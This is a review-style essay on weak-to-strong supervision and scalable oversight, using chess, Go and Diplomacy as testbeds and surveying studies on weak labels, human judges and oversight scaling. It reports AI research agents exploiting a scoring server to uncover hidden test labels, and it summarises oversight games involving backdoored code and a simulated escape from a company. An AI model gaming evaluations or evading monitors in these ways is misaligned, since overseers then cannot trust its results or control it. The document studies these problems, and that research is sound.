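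Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the same models for chess puzzles and for multiple-choice questions on science and common sense, which makes the results easier to compare. The table shows their results for a 13-billion-parameter student (OLMo2-13B) and a 1-billion-parameter supervisor, with PGRs calculated from the accuracies.

| | Multiple-choice questions | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43.1% | 28.5% |
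| Student before training | 73.8% | 0% |
| Student, unfiltered weak labels | 74.7% | 38.3% |
| Student, most trusted weak labels | 80.9% | 41.5% |
| Student, correct labels | 81.2% | 54.5% |
| PGR, unfiltered labels | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| PGR, most trusted labels | 0.99 | 0.50 |

On the multiple-choice questions, the student trained on unfiltered labels had a PGR of 0.83, but it would already have had a PGR of 0.81 without training. The labels raised its accuracy by less than a percentage point. Unfiltered training achieved 12% of the improvement that correct labels would have produced on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 70% in chess. Whether weak labels work better in chess or on general knowledge therefore depends on which baseline is used.

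Filtering labels by trust is a better candidate to carry over, since it improved on unfiltered labels in chess, Go and mathematics. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the filter on one set of math problems and used it on another, and students trained on the filtered labels achieved 89–92% of the gain from correct labels. However, the filter had to learn from correct answers in each domain, and all of these tasks had an answer key.

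The untrained student's ability also helps explain why some methods fail to transfer. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Wen and colleagues took two methods that their AI agents had developed on chatbot preferences and tried them on mathematics and programming. The best method kept nearly all of its PGR on mathematics (0.94) but reached only 0.47 on code. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much poorer for code.

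The same project shows a risk of having a referee. The agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Some changed the answer to one test question at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the hidden labels. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak supervisor. Wen and colleagues caught these tricks and disqualified the results. Without an answer key, it would be harder to tell a trick from a good method.

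### Imitation saliency and pretraining leakage

Burns and colleagues identify two ways in which their experiments may be easier than supervising a superhuman model, and both apply to chess as well as to language.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) describes one difference between its experiments and human supervision of future models as *imitation saliency*. Models trained on human writing become good at predicting what people will say. If such a model learns from human labels, it can learn either to give the right answer or to predict the labeller's answer. Both fit the training data equally well when the labeller is right, but predicting the labeller fits better when the labeller is wrong. The strong models in the 2023 experiments had little training in predicting small models, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors. Human errors may be much easier for future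 models to copy.

The other is *pretraining leakage*. The strong models had read a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well, including questions similar to those in the tests. A superhuman model's most advanced knowledge may instead come from trial and error and never have appeared in any text it read, which could make it harder to bring out. In one test of this, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise models that had learned from unlabeled pictures. These models still did much better than AlexNet.

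Later research has clarified both problems but not solved them. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that try to bring out a model's knowledge with no labels, or with labels only for much easier questions. In one test, the model had to choose which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. The researchers marked one solution at random, for example by having a character in the prompt agree with it. These marks lowered performance, and the ones that stood out most to the model lowered it most.

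Another test used a prompt about whether political statements were factually correct, but most methods picked up the statements' political leaning instead. Combining several predictors helped only partly, and no method was reliable. These tests show that a model can track a prominent feature instead of the truth the researcher wanted. They do not measure how readily a student imitates its supervisor, because they did not use a weak supervisor's labels for the hard questions.

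Chess experiments reveal little about how a supervisor conveys a goal, because in chess the goal is known and the difficulty is reaching it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example of a goal that has to be conveyed. It describes a method that searches for labels that are consistent with each other according to the model. The method did no better than guessing when the researchers secretly preferred poems that mention the sun, since knowledge about poetry would not reveal such a preference.

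The study also includes a task outside games, deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote, at which models are far better than people. Five annotators' labels were right only 60% of the time, while the dataset records the true answer. Tasks with recorded answers could give researchers weak human supervisors and a way to check answers outside board games.

### Students that learn from human mistakes

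Small models may make different mistakes from people, so experiments with human labels are a better test of imitation. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used both small models and people as supervisors in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*. Small models supervised larger ones in mathematics, database programming and following instructions safely. For the instruction-following task, the researchers also hired people to write and compare answers under time pressure.

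Student models trained on small models' flawed answers did better than those small models but copied some of their errors. The usual next step is preference training, in which the model learns from comparisons between pairs of answers. When a small model also made the comparisons, this step added little or nothing. Preference training needs a strong penalty for changing the model, to stop it from exploiting bad comparisons, but the same penalty stops it from unlearning the errors it copied.

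Ye and colleagues got better results than preference training by using the comparisons to repair the training data. When the supervisor preferred the student's answer to the original, they replaced the original with it and restarted training on the improved set. This worked better both when small models supervised and when the hired workers did. However, those workers were short of time, which differs from lacking the skill because someone who forgets a step under pressure may accept the right answer on seeing it, while someone with a mistaken belief may reject it.

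Theoretical work also finds that students can absorb their supervisor's errors. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) shows that the student's performance approaches the supervisor's unless something constrains the training. In Yao and colleagues' simplified model, the student first improves and then stalls at a level set by the supervisor's bias. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that weak labels can draw out what a model learned in pretraining, but that errors in the labels limit its accuracy.

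*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found that simply filtering out bad labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions, which leaves the student weak on hard ones. Similarly, chess models trained only on easy puzzles do not improve on hard ones. The paper's method improves the questions as well as the labels, and it reached a PGR of up to 1 for some models in mathematics.

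None of these experiments uses a student that both predicts its supervisor's mistakes well and has knowledge that never appeared in human data. In chess, researchers could create one by training a model on games between players of every level and on an engine's games against itself, then supervise it with labels from players rated 1100. If it learned to play like its supervisors, imitation saliency would be a serious problem even with a nearly perfect referee available to detect it.

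### Advice in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game that involves language and conflicting intentions. Seven players negotiate, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. They need allies to succeed, but an ally can break a promise. Meta's program CICERO plays the game and negotiates in ordinary language.

Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned CICERO into an adviser in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*. They recruited 41 players, some veterans and some who had never played, for 12 games. On every turn, each player received suggested orders, suggested messages, both or neither, chosen at random. The table gives the share of suggestions that players accepted.

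| | Orders | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% | 6.3% |
| Veterans | 6.4% | 3.4% |

Players gained most when they received both kinds of advice, and novices who received both did about as well as veterans. Receiving only suggested messages was associated with slightly worse results. The differences were small and came from only 12 games, but the pattern fits the chess results in which weaker players gain more from help.

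Acceptance rates are a poor measure of influence in Diplomacy. A chess player either plays the recommended move or doesn't, but a Diplomacy player gives orders to several units and can follow only part of the advice. Novices' orders overlapped with CICERO's by about 80% at the start of a turn and about 70% at the end, but some of that overlap would have occurred without advice. Messages are even harder to score because the game has no rules for judging them, so the researchers compared the meaning of suggested and sent messages. They found that many sent messages were variations on the advice.

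The advice sometimes suited CICERO better than the player. For example, the advice could be to attack a country the player wanted as an ally. A chess adviser can avoid a similar fault by modelling the player's strength. A Diplomacy adviser also has to work out what the player is trying to do, and Gu and colleagues say their system could not do this at the level of overall plans.

### Judging answers about law and medicine

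Evidence from professional fields fits the pattern from centaur chess, in which people add little to a much stronger machine. In *Confirmation bias*, 192 people without specialist knowledge each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question a language model, which they knew was usually but not always right.

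Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. Talking to the model therefore raised their accuracy by 16 percentage points (augmentation) but left them 4 points less accurate than the model alone (a synergy of −4). Showing people arguments for both answers did not raise their overall accuracy, but it made them more accurate when the model was wrong, which is when supervision is most useful.

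The study also re-examined the first sandwiching trial, in which people working with an assistant outscored the assistant alone. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. Much of the benefit may have come from people answering the questions they knew and trusting the assistant on the rest. This strategy works only while people can answer some questions that the assistant can't.

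Conversation can still help in ways that a recommended chess move cannot. In 72 cases, participants reached the right answer although the model had chosen the wrong one when first asked directly. In 40 of these, they had caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. In 20 others, the model simply gave the right answer during the conversation.

### Simulating people outside games

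Few fields have an archive like Lichess's, so researchers who want to simulate people usually ask a general language model to act as someone of a given ability. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) uses the typical design, in which the same model works first with no role and then as a student of low, average or high ability.

Simulating people with models works best for predicting how hard a question is. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) used open models to simulate pupils at four levels of mathematical skill. Question difficulty for the simulated pupils correlated with difficulty for real pupils at 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12.

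The simulations were much worse at predicting which mistakes pupils make. Simulated and real pupils had the same most common wrong answer on only 31–47% of questions, modestly better than chance. Maia had the advantage of learning from people's actual mistakes, while the simulated pupils were based on a prompt.

Capable models also have trouble acting as if they knew less. Most models with weaker mathematical ability simulated pupils better than stronger models did. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites earlier research in which models often failed to perform at the level they were told to simulate, and the most capable could not suppress what they knew. Chess networks that keep stronger knowledge at low rating settings pose a related risk, but their moves do match those of weak players.

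In programming, language models simulate students' errors less accurately on problems that students struggle with more. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) measured this by counting the edits needed to turn a model's faulty program into the most similar program by a real student. In an experiment on supervision, a weak supervisor's mistakes matter most on these harder problems.

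A single level of ability may also be the wrong thing to simulate. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) argues that trainee teachers need to practise on simulated students with particular strengths and weaknesses, so it proposes controlling each skill separately. A chess rating also hides such differences, but it still predicts results well because every game draws on roughly the same mix of skills. A pupil's lessons or a programmer's projects draw on different skills from week to week.

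### Separate ratings for overseers and the systems they oversee

A high rating for general ability does not show how well a system supervises. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models compete in four games in which one side tries to evade the other's oversight. They gave each model one Elo rating as overseer and another as evader, then related both to a third Elo rating for the model's general ability.

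These ratings yield estimates of how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 general points stronger. The estimates allow for a chain of intermediate overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger model.

| Game | The overseer's task | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
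| Backdoor code | Detect hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| War game | Stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

With the same gap in general ability, oversight was about five times as likely to succeed in debate as in the war game. In debate, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading the judge. With backdoors, evaders gained more from ability than overseers did, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked.

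Chess experiments with a fixed rating gap would not detect these differences. If researchers test whether a player rated 1500 can supervise one rated 1900, they are assuming that skill at playing is also skill at supervising. They could check this by giving each player a second rating, based on how well they tell good advice from bad.

The numbers themselves are unlikely to hold outside these games. In the war game, another language model decided what happened and whether the AI system had escaped, so the referee was much less reliable than Stockfish. Engels and colleagues also note that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

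### High ratings and rare failures

Ratings measure average results against the opponents in a pool, so they give little evidence of how a player would do against someone who looks for a particular weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These programs won nearly all their games against a version of KataGo far stronger than any human, although amateurs could easily beat the programs.

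Amateurs can beat the attacking programs that beat KataGo, but would normally lose to KataGo itself. Elo cannot represent this result because it places all players on one line, where anyone who beats the attackers should also beat KataGo. The attackers won by leading KataGo into unusual situations in which it made terrible mistakes, not by playing Go well. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help, and training KataGo against the attack did not fully protect it.

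A rating can hide such a weakness. Suppose a program scores 90% against its usual opponents, and a fatal weakness comes up by chance in one of every thousand games. Losing those games would lower its score to 89.9%, a drop of about 2 Elo points, even though an opponent who could trigger the weakness in every game would always win.

This finding carries over better than most because it disproves the general claim that very high average skill guarantees safety against rare failures. KataGo failed despite such skill, and Go would seem a favourable case for the claim, since KataGo learned by playing against an opponent that was always trying to beat it. A medical or coding system with an excellent average score could have similar weaknesses, although the Go result does not show how common or easy to find they are.

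The result also affects how far engines can be trusted to grade play. KataGo's grades for ordinary professional games are probably sound, because the players were not trying to reach positions it misjudges. Grades used to train a system may be less reliable, because training could lead the system towards whatever the grader gets wrong.

### Does failure in chess predict failure elsewhere?

Defenders of games as testbeds can answer many of these objections. Chess gives a supervision method favorable conditions because the goal is clear, the supervisor's skill is known and a referee can measure the result. A method that fails there is unlikely to work on harder tasks with worse measurement. Researchers could therefore use games to screen out bad methods with little effort, even if success in a game were only weak evidence that a method would work elsewhere.

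The 2023 results of Burns and colleagues contradict the general rule that a method which fails in chess will fail elsewhere. Plain training on weak labels did badly in chess when the student was much stronger than its supervisor, so a researcher using chess as a screen would have rejected it. Yet on language tasks the same method often recovered more than half of the performance gap across similar differences in size. Bootstrapping would have passed the screen, but it didn't help with reward modelling. Only the mistaken rejection counts against the screen's defenders, since they don't claim that success in chess is enough.

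The language results may be too optimistic, because the students had read many correct answers to similar questions and perhaps needed little from the weak labels. If superhuman systems have knowledge that never appeared in human text, the poor results in chess may be the better guide. But the chess models had also seen many games by good players, and the chess results are mixed even for plain training. In the 2026 experiments, students that could solve no puzzles beforehand learned quite well from weak labels in one family of models and less well in another.

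Failure in chess is good evidence against a method only if the cause of the failure would also be present in other work. Chess is easier to measure than other work, but it may be harder in other ways. A chess student has to choose from dozens of moves instead of two answers, and a supervisor who sees only a recommended move cannot catch the adviser in a contradiction. Researchers can often test whether such a difference caused the failure by changing one condition at a time, for example by offering the student two moves instead of all the legal ones, or by letting the supervisor question the adviser.
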